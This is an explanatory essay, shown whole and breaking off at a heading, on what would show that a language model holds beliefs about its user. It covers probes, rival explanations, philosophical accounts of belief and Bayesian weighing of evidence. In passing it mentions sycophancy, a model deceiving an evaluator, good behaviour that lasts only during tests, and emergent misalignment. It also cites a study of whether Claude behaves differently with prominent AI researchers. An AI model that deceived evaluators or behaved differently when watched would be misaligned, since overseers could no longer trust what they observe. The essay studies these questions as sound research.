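# What evidence shows that a language model has beliefs about its user

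## What it means to say that a model believes something about its user

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, adjust their answers to who seems to be asking. Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for "the exchange rate with the dollar". The model gives the rate for the euro, although the user never mentioned France or the euro. It is natural to say that the model believes the user is French. Researchers similarly say that models believe a user is a novice, a woman or a safety tester. They often mean this as shorthand, but several concerns about these systems, including flattery, deception and good behaviour that lasts only as long as a test, depend on how literally true it is.

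*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Eiffel Tower exchange to illustrate an implicit inference, and gives two signs of one. The model's answers are consistent, so when the user asks for "the capital", it answers Paris. Its answers also depend on the input, so a mention of Shibuya Crossing, a junction in Tokyo, would have led it to assume Japan. Both signs are useful, but they don't settle what the model believes about the user, because an American planning a week in Paris might write the same messages, and the euro would be the right answer for her too.

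### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the process with the fragment "Mike Trout plays for the". The model splits the fragment into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then runs these lists through a series of processing steps called layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes the list for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. These lists are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next.

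To the model, a chat is one long text. Special markers show where the system's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies begin, and the model normally continues the text from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. It can also continue from the user's marker. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) had models write the user's next turn to test whether they encode anything about what follows their own answer. From the model's side, the user, or "interlocutor", is whoever or whatever produces the messages marked as the user's, which could be a person, another program or an evaluator running a test.

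The trained model stays the same while millions of people use it. On a discussion page for *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues, a reader asked how a read-only program could store anything about one user. The reply was that the information comes from the conversation, and the model holds it in the activations it computes while processing it. Products that appear to remember people also leave the model unchanged and instead add stored notes or an e-mail address to the text it processes.

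A user model is something inside a language model that represents properties of the user and shapes the language model's answers. Anthropic, which develops Claude, compares a model trained to predict text to an author who has to understand the characters in a story, because continuing a forum thread well requires simulating the goals and habits of the people writing in it. This makes it likely that language models have user models, but it doesn't show that one influenced a particular answer to a particular user.

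### Four claims in one sentence

"The model believes its user is a woman" can mean several things, and they differ in strength.

The weakest reading of the claim that a model believes something about its user is that the user's text contains the information. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how much can be recovered from text alone, using synthetic conversations in which chatbots played users of a given age, gender, education or social class. It trained a classifier, without a language model, on weighted counts of words and short strings of letters. The classifier identified the right one of four age groups in 98% of conversations (chance is 25%) and the right gender in 92% (chance is 50%). We would not ordinarily say that such a classifier believes anything about a user's age, even though it predicts it accurately.

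A stronger reading is that the model's activations carry information about the user. The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot hold more about the user than the text does, but they can hold it in a form that is easy to extract. Researchers usually check for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A newer method, which Anthropic researchers describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, trains one copy of a model to put activations into words and a second copy to rebuild the activations from those words. Applied to Claude models up to Opus 4.6, it produced descriptions that mention traits of the user such as gender. A probe also needs to beat a classifier that uses only word counts, a requirement that is easy to overlook. The best published probes for Garg's conversations scored 98% on age and 94% on gender, hardly better than the word counts. Garg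 concludes that such scores cannot establish that the model has a user model, but do not show that it lacks one.

Another part of the claim is that the model uses the information in its activations to answer. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) shows why this needs separate evidence. Bogdan and Lindsey gave the model Qwen3-32B lists of characters such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Their probes could read a character's trait from the activations at that character's own words and at the next character's words. They then swapped in activations from a run where Alice had a different trait, and asked whether anyone in the list was tall. Swapping the activations at Alice's words changed the answer. Swapping them at Bob's words had almost no effect, even though the probes could read Alice's trait there. The copy at Bob's words did help when the question was who came after Alice. A claim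 that a model uses information therefore needs to specify what the model uses it for.

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) study two links between the user and the answer. They measure how the user's traits change the model's activations, then edit the activations directly to test how such changes affect the reply.

The claim that a model *believes* its user is a woman is stronger still, and how much stronger depends on which philosophical account of belief one accepts. On any account, beliefs can be false. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on who the model takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is. A readout's accuracy about users' true gender does not establish that it recovers what the model believes their gender to be. Choi and colleagues compare their readouts with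 a "revealed belief" instead of users' true attributes. A revealed belief is the attribute implied by the model's answers to follow-up requests. If a man asks what to wear to a wedding and the model suggests a dress, the revealed belief is that he is a woman.

### Other ways to get the same answer

The most persistent alternative is the text-cue explanation, which holds that the model responds to words in the prompt without representing the person who wrote them. "Eiffel Tower" and "euro" often appear together in training text, and that association alone might explain why a model mentions euros in reply to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

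In a public talk, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) described a probe for socioeconomic status that classed a user as wealthy after the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!". The probe might have detected what the model represented about the user, or only the association between the word "Rolls-Royce" and wealth; the speakers asked whether they had found "a world model or a word model". They tested makes of car from Kia to Rolls-Royce in three sentences: "I have a … car", "My dad has a … car" and "George told me his friend has a … car". If the probe responds only to words, a more expensive make should raise the reading by the same amount in all three sentences. If it responds to a representation of the user, the make should matter a great deal when the user owns the car and very little when George's friend does. The father's car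 should have an intermediate effect, since rich fathers tend to have well-off children. Viégas and Wattenberg took the results as support for a model of the user.

The text-cue explanation can still account for any single pair of sentences, since "I have" is also a cue, and a model could learn a rule about neighbouring words that discounts George's friend. But the explanation becomes harder to defend as tests separate the words from the person in new ways. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a 2025 study, includes one such test, using age readings from the small model Llama-3.2 3B. When the text announced that a different user had taken over, the reading switched immediately to the new user's age group; without the announcement, the change typically took about one turn. The old user's words were still in the conversation, so a simple tally of cues would have kept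 counting them.

A model can pass tests like these without representing the user differently from other people. Bogdan and Lindsey let the user describe themselves in one turn of a game that was otherwise about invented characters. The user's traits appeared in the activations in much the same form as the characters' traits. Perhaps the model tracks which traits belong to whom, with the user as one person among several, which would be enough to get the Rolls-Royce sentences right.

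Other evidence suggests that models respond to the wording of a cue rather than to a belief about the user. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed the same attribute to seven models in six ways, including an outright statement, a typical name and a history of earlier chats. In one example, Gemma-3-27B answers no to a health question when the prompt states that the user is male, and yes when the prompt gives a male name. A belief that the user is a man should lead to the same answer however the model formed it. A name may produce only a partial belief, and average responses did correlate strongly across the six cues, so the cues have something in common. Still, the differences were large enough to change which groups appeared to get different treatment, so testing one cue is not enough to show that a model has a belief about men.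 Holmov and colleagues found a similar gap inside the model. Probes trained on prompts with a planted cue scored 0.98 or 0.99, where 1 is perfect, on other prompts of that kind, but only about 0.4 on what the same models inferred from natural conversations.

A second rival explanation is that the model makes the same default guess about everybody. Viégas noticed that ChatGPT addressed her in the masculine in Portuguese until she mentioned wearing a dress. The forum post *What gives you away* (2026) measures such a default in a small Llama model. A probe gave a reading of 94% male for a neutral message, and "As a mum of three" lowered it to about 50%. On the logarithmic scale the probe uses, "mum" moved the reading as far towards female as "dad" moved it towards male, so the 50% is less absurd than it looks. The evidence that the model believes something about this user is the shift from the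 default, not the default itself.

A model's default assumptions about its user also vary with how they are measured. Holmov and colleagues found that, averaged over their corpus, their three models took the user to be male, European and middle-income, but were highly confident only that the user had good intentions. Choi and colleagues report that their Llama models assume the user is in the United States. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, but Holmov and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, while Choi and colleagues examined the assumptions in its answers to bare requests.

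The last rival explanation is that the question itself suggests the answer. Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models for variants of "Write a story about me in 3rd person" to learn which gender the models had inferred from the preceding chat. The main character was almost always female, regardless of who the user was. They eventually found two requests that worked for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model, a Wikipedia-style biography box and an obituary. For the larger model, and for other attributes, they found none without a heavy bias. The exchange-rate question has the same flaw. Someone who asks for a rate *with* the dollar presumably holds another currency, and the euro is the most likely one whether or not the user has mentioned a tower.

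### Traits of the user and beliefs of the user

"The user is a novice" is a first-order claim: the model represents a fact about the person. "The user thinks the code works" is second-order, because what the model has to represent is itself a belief. (Psychologists who study theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, count one step lower and call an opinion about what someone else thinks first-order.)

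Second-order claims, which are about what the model believes the user believes, are harder to support. When a user says their code works, evidence for such a claim has to separate the user's view of the code from the model's own. If the code does work, the two views agree, and the model's answers can't distinguish them. The test is informative when the code is broken and the user is confident that it works. Even then, the text-cue explanation is possible, because the model may simply be going along with the words "it works" in the prompt.

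First-order claims are enough for many purposes. A model needs only a view of what the user is like to simplify its answers for beginners, recommend cheaper flights to people it takes to be poor, or recognise an evaluator. Deceiving that evaluator on purpose also involves a second-order belief, about what the evaluator will come to think. Sycophancy can be of either kind. Praising a poet gently because they seem fragile requires only a first-order belief. Giving up a correct answer because the user stated a false one seems to require a second-order belief, unless the false statement has its effect merely by being in the text. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that sycophancy and deception could require a model to represent what is true, what the user believes and what it wants the user to believe. They offer this as a direction for research and did not test it.

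### From a claim to a verdict

Anyone who says that a model believes something about its user should first specify the claim and then the standard a state must meet to count as a belief. The evidence should differ depending on whether that claim or a rival is true. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison to test whether Claude behaves differently with well-known AI researchers. It pairs each researcher with an invented person who has the same employer but an unknown name. With the famous names, Claude's reported confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower on average than with ordinary users. With the invented people, the shift was in the same direction but smaller, so the employer accounts for part of the effect and the famous name adds to it. This evidence supports the claim that Claude's answers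 depend on whether it is given a famous name, but not the claim that Claude believes it is being watched.

If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and the model gives a price in euros, that one reply is almost no evidence that the model believes the user lives in France, since it might give anyone the same reply. If replacing the Eiffel Tower with Shibuya Crossing changes the euros to yen, the place mentioned affects the currency. If "I can see the Eiffel Tower from my kitchen" produces euros and "my sister sent me a photo of the Eiffel Tower" does not, the model is separating where users live from what they happen to mention. And if a single edit to the activations changes the currency, the capital the model names and where it says to renew a driving licence, the model is using a representation of the user's country. More tests of the currency would not settle whether that representation should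 be called a belief.

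## Standards for calling a state a belief

Suppose a single edit to a model's activations changes the currency it quotes, the capital it names and the office where it tells a user to renew a driving licence. Whether the model believed, before the edit, that the user lives in France depends on what a belief is. Philosophers disagree about that, but most use the word in an undemanding sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes it as roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case, for instance that a coffee mug is on the desk. Belief in this sense doesn't require reflection, so a model would not have to reflect on its user to have beliefs about her.

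Philosophers disagree mostly about whether belief depends on behaviour or on what is inside the head. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is inside his head. Some philosophers would say he has beliefs about filing deadlines because he behaves exactly like someone who does. Others hold that he has such beliefs only if something in his head represents the deadlines and plays the right role there. Language models are nearly the opposite case, because researchers can read every number inside them but see little behaviour other than text.

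### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

On dispositional accounts, believing something means being prone to act and react as if it were true. Philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* includes three kinds of disposition: to behave, to draw conclusions and to have certain experiences. A shop assistant who believes that a customer is a beginner explains things slowly, infers that the customer won't know the jargon, and feels surprised when the customer finishes the job alone.

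Counting felt surprise as part of belief is a problem for language models, which may not feel anything. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* counts conscious experience among the facts that determine what someone believes, and excludes only deep facts about how the mind works. But for language models, he has proposed a reduced notion of belief that leaves experience out. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adopts a version of this notion, in which a model believes a statement if, when asked directly, it consistently affirms the statement or things consistent with it.

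Ward and colleagues tested the coherence of models' beliefs with sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". Among the cases where a model accepted the first two, they counted how often it accepted the third. Claude Instant 1.2, an early Anthropic model, was both the most accurate and the most coherent, and larger models did only somewhat better than smaller ones. A similar test of beliefs about a user could use "The user is a nurse", "Nurses work in health care" and "The user works in health care". Ward and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions are limited evidence of belief. They are even more limited for beliefs about users, since a model can decline to guess someone's gender when asked but reveal a belief about it in the clothes it recommends.

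Dispositions can also be present in some situations and absent in others. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* allows for "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right either to say that a person has a belief or to deny it. Gemma-3-27B may be such a case, because it answered a health question differently when the user was stated to be male than when the user had a male name. On a dispositional account, once we have described exactly when the model treats the user as a man, nothing further inside the model would settle whether it believes the user is one.

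Interpretive accounts also start from behaviour, but their test is whether attributing beliefs to a system helps an observer predict what it does. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this strategy the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously".

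Attributing a belief to a model is useful when it predicts replies that a simpler rule would get wrong. Without this requirement, anything could count as having beliefs. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. These attributions correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, so they add no predictive power. Similarly, if a model quotes prices in euros to everybody, saying that it believes a particular user is French doesn't help predict which currency it will quote.

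Dennett considers whether a thermostat believes the room is too cold. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its state a belief about temperature. He then imagines giving it an eye that can detect shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to imagine the device doing any other job and more natural to say that its states are about heat.

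If a state in a language model affected only which currency the model mentions, it could represent the user's country, the topic of the conversation or the word "Eiffel", just as the state of the simple thermostat has several possible interpretations. If it also affects the model's spelling and which licensing office and public holidays it mentions, the user's country becomes the best interpretation. Dennett concludes that rich behaviour severely limits what a believer's internal structure can be, so that structure matters more to his view than it first appears.

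Researchers can apply the predictive standard without asking a model about its beliefs. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of profiles with graded attributes. They compared the attribute a model reported as most important with the one indicated by a statistical model of its choices. Researchers could similarly estimate how strongly a user's apparent expertise affects answer length, then test the estimate on new users. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, likewise favours attributing beliefs to models when their behaviour is coherent enough for those beliefs to predict it.

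Donald Davidson and David Lewis set the interpreter a harder task. Davidson imagined having to work out a creature's beliefs and the meanings of its words together, with no prior knowledge of its language. Lewis (1974) starts with the physical facts about a man called Karl, down to his particles, and asks what he believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis therefore allows evidence from inside the head, although he still looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what Karl does. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he called this formulation unduly individualistic, since Karl is not the only one of his kind. Similarly, a language model's state that is ambiguous in one conversation may have a clear role across thousands of them.

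A long-standing weakness of behavioural standards is that behaviour depends on more than a single belief. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. The encyclopedia also mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. A model trained never to comment on a user's race might likewise have a belief about it, so its silence would be poor evidence that it has none.

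### Belief as an inner state with a job

On representational accounts, someone believes that it is raining if they have an inner representation of rain that plays the right role. They must be able to use it to draw conclusions and work out how to get what they want.

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a state could carry information and steer behaviour without being a belief. He gave the example of certain marine bacteria containing tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere guide them down towards deeper water and away from oxygen that would harm them. He thought belief required an integrated collection of such systems, some of them acquired through learning, though exactly how rich a collection was partly a question of terminology. A representation of gender that affected only a language model's choice of pronouns would be closer to the magnet than to a belief.

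Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the idea of representation into three conditions that researchers can test. Activations represent a property of the input if they meet all of them:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

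Information and use help explain a system's successes, and misrepresentation helps explain its failures. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something inside BERT can misrepresent the word's part of speech. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. They also concern representations in parts of a system, not what the system as a whole believes, so a state could meet all of them without being a belief.

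Misrepresentation matters especially for claims about users, because mistakes can reveal what a state is about. Suppose a man pastes in a message from his wife that begins "As a mum of three" and asks how to reply. If a state only registers the word "mum", it is correct, but if it represents the user as a woman, it is wrong. To tell which of these the state does, a researcher has to look at how the rest of the model uses it. On Harding's account, a representation is incorrect if it leads the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. If the man then asks what to wear to a wedding, and the state causes the model to suggest a dress, the model is treating him as a woman.

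*Representation in large language models* (2025) has almost the same information condition and similar requirements about use, but drops the third condition, that the state can misrepresent, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The choice makes little practical difference for the husband's message, because the suggested dress is good evidence about what the state represents whether or not the definition of "represents" includes the possibility of error.

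Schwitzgebel's more basic objection is that defenders of representational accounts must say which representation plays the causal role of the belief, and he doubts that they can. For instance, the model that Bogdan and Lindsey studied held two copies of Alice's height and used them for different questions. It is not obvious which copy, if either, is the belief that Alice is tall, but a dispositionalist does not have to choose between them.

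### Four criteria for beliefs about the world

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a standard specifically for language models. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can inspect all of a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a way for the model to tag a sentence as true or false and use the tag to decide what to write. They give four criteria, each of which a representation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree.

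**Accuracy** means that a probe's readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. This matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well, and false ones usually wouldn't. Davidson similarly held that an interpreter has to begin by assuming that a speaker is right about most things, such as whether it is raining. But a probe can also be accurate because it detects a property that merely coincides with truth in the test data, such as whether a statement is easy to verify online.

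Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) noticed that the data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would score about 50%. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not fix the problem. A probe that detected whether "Paris", "capital" and "France" go together would fail in the same way, because those words still go together when "not" is added.

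**Coherence** means that the readings obey logic, at least roughly, and do not depend on phrasing. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. The readings should also extend to combinations of sentences, and degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability. Without this, it would be hard to say that the model has one view of the world. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the probabilities that the Milky Way has an even and an odd number of stars should sum to one. But coherent readings may track something other than the model's beliefs, such as what most Westerners believe or what would be true in some imaginary world, since these are fairly coherent too. Collin Burns and colleagues built a probing method largely on coherence, and it also failed on negated sentences.

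**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. This criterion is mainly practical, because people want to read a model's beliefs where they don't already know the answer, and so need a method that works beyond the examples used to build it. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge some weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Uniformity alone doesn't show that a state is a belief, since a measure of how often similar sentences appear in training text might work equally well across subjects.

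**Use** means that the representation affects the model's output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The right effect is usually hard to predict without knowing the model's goal, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. An edit that disrupted the model's representation of the word "umbrella" might also make it choose the newspaper, so a changed answer doesn't by itself identify what the researcher edited.

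Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria. They trained linear probes both on the main stream of activations that runs through a model's layers and on individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging, and Mendozza and Søgaard argue that they support attributing beliefs on some standard accounts, including minimal functionalism. (Functionalists hold that what makes a state a belief is what causes it and what it causes.)

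This is much stronger evidence than the 2023 probes provided. The main reservation is coherence, on which those probes failed. Models could score moderately on coherence by representing something close to truth, such as plausibility, that usually matches it.

### What changes when the belief is about a user

Herrmann and Levinstein, like Mendozza and Søgaard, write about beliefs about the world. A model has had millions of chances to learn where Paris is, but may know a user only from three messages about a broken boiler. All four criteria therefore need some adjustment for beliefs about a user.

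The accuracy standard changes the most when it is applied to beliefs about users. A model trained on most of the internet should know where Paris is, but it could reasonably conclude that a woman is a man if she writes like most of the men in its training data. If a readout gives "woman" in that case, it matches the user but may not match the model's belief. Scoring readouts against users' true attributes would count it as correct either way.

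Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided against it, mainly because it is hard to know which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading so much text. This is less of a problem for beliefs about users. Most of the evidence about a particular user is in the conversation, and a researcher can write the conversation, including one designed to mislead. Lewis's version of charity, under which we attribute to someone the errors we would have made with their evidence and training, fits this situation well. The adjusted criterion would require the readout to be right when a user writes "I'm 71". When the evidence is misleading, the readout should match the mistake a sensible reader would make, and the model's other answers should rest on the same mistake.

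The negation test also applies to beliefs about the user. "I'm a nurse" and "People always assume I'm a nurse, but I'm a plumber" both contain the word "nurse", but only the first speaker is one. If an occupation probe gives the same reading for both, it is detecting the word rather than a belief about the user's occupation.

For users, coherence means that the traits a model infers are consistent with each other. Someone who lives in Paris lives in France, so a model should be at least as confident that the user lives in France as that they live in Paris. Its probabilities for the different age groups should sum to one, and it should not infer that the same user is both under 18 and retired. Coherence is different from matching a stereotype. A model might infer that a user is a nurse, therefore a woman, and therefore on a modest income, even though none of these traits follows from the others.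 Nursing vocabulary could also trigger all three inferences separately through word associations, in which case the combination would not be evidence of a belief about the user.

A better test of coherence is whether correcting one assumption also changes related ones. If a model assumes a user is retired and she then mentions that she is 16, its assumptions about her pension and grandchildren should change too, even though she mentioned neither. The encyclopedia similarly notes that moving a mountain on a map immediately changes its distance from everything else, whereas changing one sentence in a list leaves the others as they were.

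Uniformity is harder to apply, because there is no reason for age and gender to share a direction in activation space. One could apply a general truth probe to sentences such as "The user is a woman", or use a separate probe for each trait and require it to work across topics and regardless of how the trait came up. Even the second test is demanding. The probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on planted cues would fail it, because they did much worse on natural conversations.

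How a model uses a belief is in some ways easier to test when the belief is about its user, since we know roughly how a belief about expertise should affect a reply. The effect should depend on what the user wants, so a representation that simplifies every reply works more like a reflex than a belief. For example, if a novice asks for a paragraph that will impress her professor, a model that believes she is a novice shouldn't simplify the paragraph.

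Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief also requires some stability over time. The question is hard to avoid for beliefs about users, because the model forms them during the conversation and may revise them several times. Under the standard Bayesian rule, the probability of anything after learning evidence E should equal its earlier probability given E, or P₁(·) = P₀(· | E). No one should expect a chatbot to follow this exactly, but it should keep its estimate of a user's age when the subject changes and revise it if the user gives a different age.

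### The sceptics' case

Some critics doubt that language models have any beliefs. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that a language model on its own has no real knowledge because it only predicts how a text continues. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and they came to track the truth about some things because doing so helped. Similarly, representing who is writing might help a model predict what comes next. This reply shows only that training on prediction does not rule out beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representations that meet their criteria.

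Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection in 2020, about meaning. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (2024) presents it as the question of how a model that receives only text, with no perception and no body, can understand prompts about the outside world. Philosophers and linguists have replied in two main ways. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that models can refer to things, drawing on the idea that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill locate meaning in the relations among a system's internal concepts, which text alone might provide.

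The objection that a text-only model lacks a direct connection to what it writes about is weaker when the subject is its user. The user's messages cause the model's activations, its replies affect what she writes next, and she can tell it that it is wrong about her. This gives the model a more direct connection to her than to almost anything else it writes about. The objection still has some force, because the model learned concepts such as "novice" and "woman" from text.

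### The network or the character

Shanahan and colleagues later suggested thinking of chatbots as role-players. When an actor playing Othello says that Desdemona is unfaithful, we don't conclude that the actor believes it. Perhaps the "beliefs" in a chatbot's replies likewise belong to a character rather than to the network that produces it. Ward and colleagues adopt this idea and treat coherent belief as a trait of the characters a model plays.

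Models can keep a character's beliefs separate from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. Capable models answered "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked the cup's actual color. Content found inside a model may therefore represent someone else's opinion.

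In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether role-play changes what a model represents as true. They had models play historical figures and focused on claims that the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false. For Darwin, one was that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. They scored these claims with a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also challenged the claims with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" to see whether the models would back down.

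Ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers taught Llama 3.3 70B to play characters convincingly, but it raised the probe scores of the outdated claims by only 0.05, and the model defended just 14% of those claims when challenged. The model playing Darwin, for example, withdrew its claim about the ether and said, still in character, that it was no physicist. A more thorough form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended 62% of the claims.

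For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it malicious much more broadly. This training raised the probe scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims tested. The misaligned model defended false claims about as often as the model with thorough character training, but the probe scores suggest that misalignment changed what the model represents as true much more than character training did.

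Even light role-play had some effect on the probe's scores. For all 15 characters, with both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, the probe gave higher truth scores to false claims the character would have accepted than to false claims the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than belief. Overall, the results fit the actor comparison for lightly prompted characters, but less well as training goes deeper.

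The same ambiguity affects claims about users. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to play a primary-school teacher talking to a seven-year-old, and the user asks about depreciation schedules. If the model explains them with apples, the teacher it is playing believes that the user is seven, but the network may still represent the user as an adult. A researcher could adapt Sturgeon and colleagues' design to probe statements about the user with and without the role. On the role-play view, the ordinary helpful assistant is also a character, so the ambiguity remains even when the model has not been assigned a role. The claim "the model believes its user is a novice" is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies whether "the model" means the assistant or the network.

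### Weighing a piece of evidence

Whatever standard we choose, evidence supports a belief only if it is more likely when the model has the belief than when it doesn't. When the rival is the text-cue explanation, the relevant number is a ratio:

P(E | belief) / P(E | text cue)

The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the belief explanation is correct, divided by the probability of seeing it if the text-cue explanation is correct. A ratio above 1 favours belief, one below 1 favours the text cue, and one near 1 is almost no evidence either way. The odds we give to belief after the test are the odds we gave it before, multiplied by this ratio.

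Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model either believes its user lives in France or is only responding to cues in the text, and that we start out thinking the second is four times as likely. The belief then has a probability of 20%. A user who can see the Eiffel Tower from her kitchen asks what a stamp costs, and the model answers in euros. The probability of this answer is 0.95 if the model has the belief and 0.90 if it is only responding to "Eiffel Tower". The ratio is 1.06, so the answer raises the probability of the belief to 21%.

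Next, we test the model with a user whose sister sent her a photo of the Eiffel Tower, and the model does not assume euros. We had given this result a probability of 0.80 if the model forms beliefs about where users live, and 0.20 if it responds to the words. The ratio is 4, which raises the probability of belief to about 51%. If the model had assumed euros for this user too, the ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.80, or one quarter, and the probability would have fallen to about 6%. The photo was the better test because the two explanations predicted different results.

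This calculation is easy to misuse by counting the same evidence more than once. If the model also gives the price of coffee in euros, we shouldn't multiply by 1.06 again, since an association that produced euros for stamps would almost certainly produce them for coffee. The ratio also compares only two explanations, and both could be wrong if the model assumes that everyone uses euros.

A defender of the text-cue explanation can also change it after the fact, for example by saying that "my sister sent me" is a cue that cancels "Eiffel Tower". The new rule makes the result with the photo less surprising, but it is more complicated and should have started with a lower probability. It is fairer to ask the defender to state the rule before the next test.

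The standard also affects how likely the evidence would be if the model had the belief. If belief is a pattern of behaviour, a model that never acts as though its user is a woman almost certainly doesn't believe that the user is a woman. If belief is an inner state, the model might believe it but have learned not to show it in its answers, so the absence of such behaviour is weaker evidence against the belief. The table lists the evidence each standard requires to show that a model believes a claim about its user.

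| Standard | What a belief is | Evidence needed about a user | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | A pattern of tendencies to act, infer and, in people, feel | Replies and inferences that treat the user the same way across many requests | Replies that change with how the trait came up |
| Interpretive | Whatever makes the system predictable as a rational agent | Correct predictions of new replies that simpler rules get wrong | A word association or default guess that predicts equally well |
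| Representational (information, use, misrepresentation) | An inner state that carries information, does a belief's job and can be wrong | A readout of the trait, edits that change replies, and cases where the model treats the user as something they are not | Information that is readable but makes no difference to the replies |
| Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use | An inner representation that meets all four criteria to a high degree | Correct readings in plain cases, sensible mistakes in misleading ones, traits that fit together, and one readout that works across topics and cues | Readings that fail on negated sentences or new kinds of cue |
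| Any inner-state standard, applied to the network and not its character | A representation that does not depend on the role being played | Readings of the user that stay the same when the role changes | Readings that follow whatever the role says about the user |

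## Inferring the belief from what the model says and does

Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models such as GPT-4.1, so they have to infer what those models believe from their text. A researcher can ask the model what it thinks of the user, or can infer what it assumes about the user from its other replies. These two methods often give different results.

### Asking the model outright

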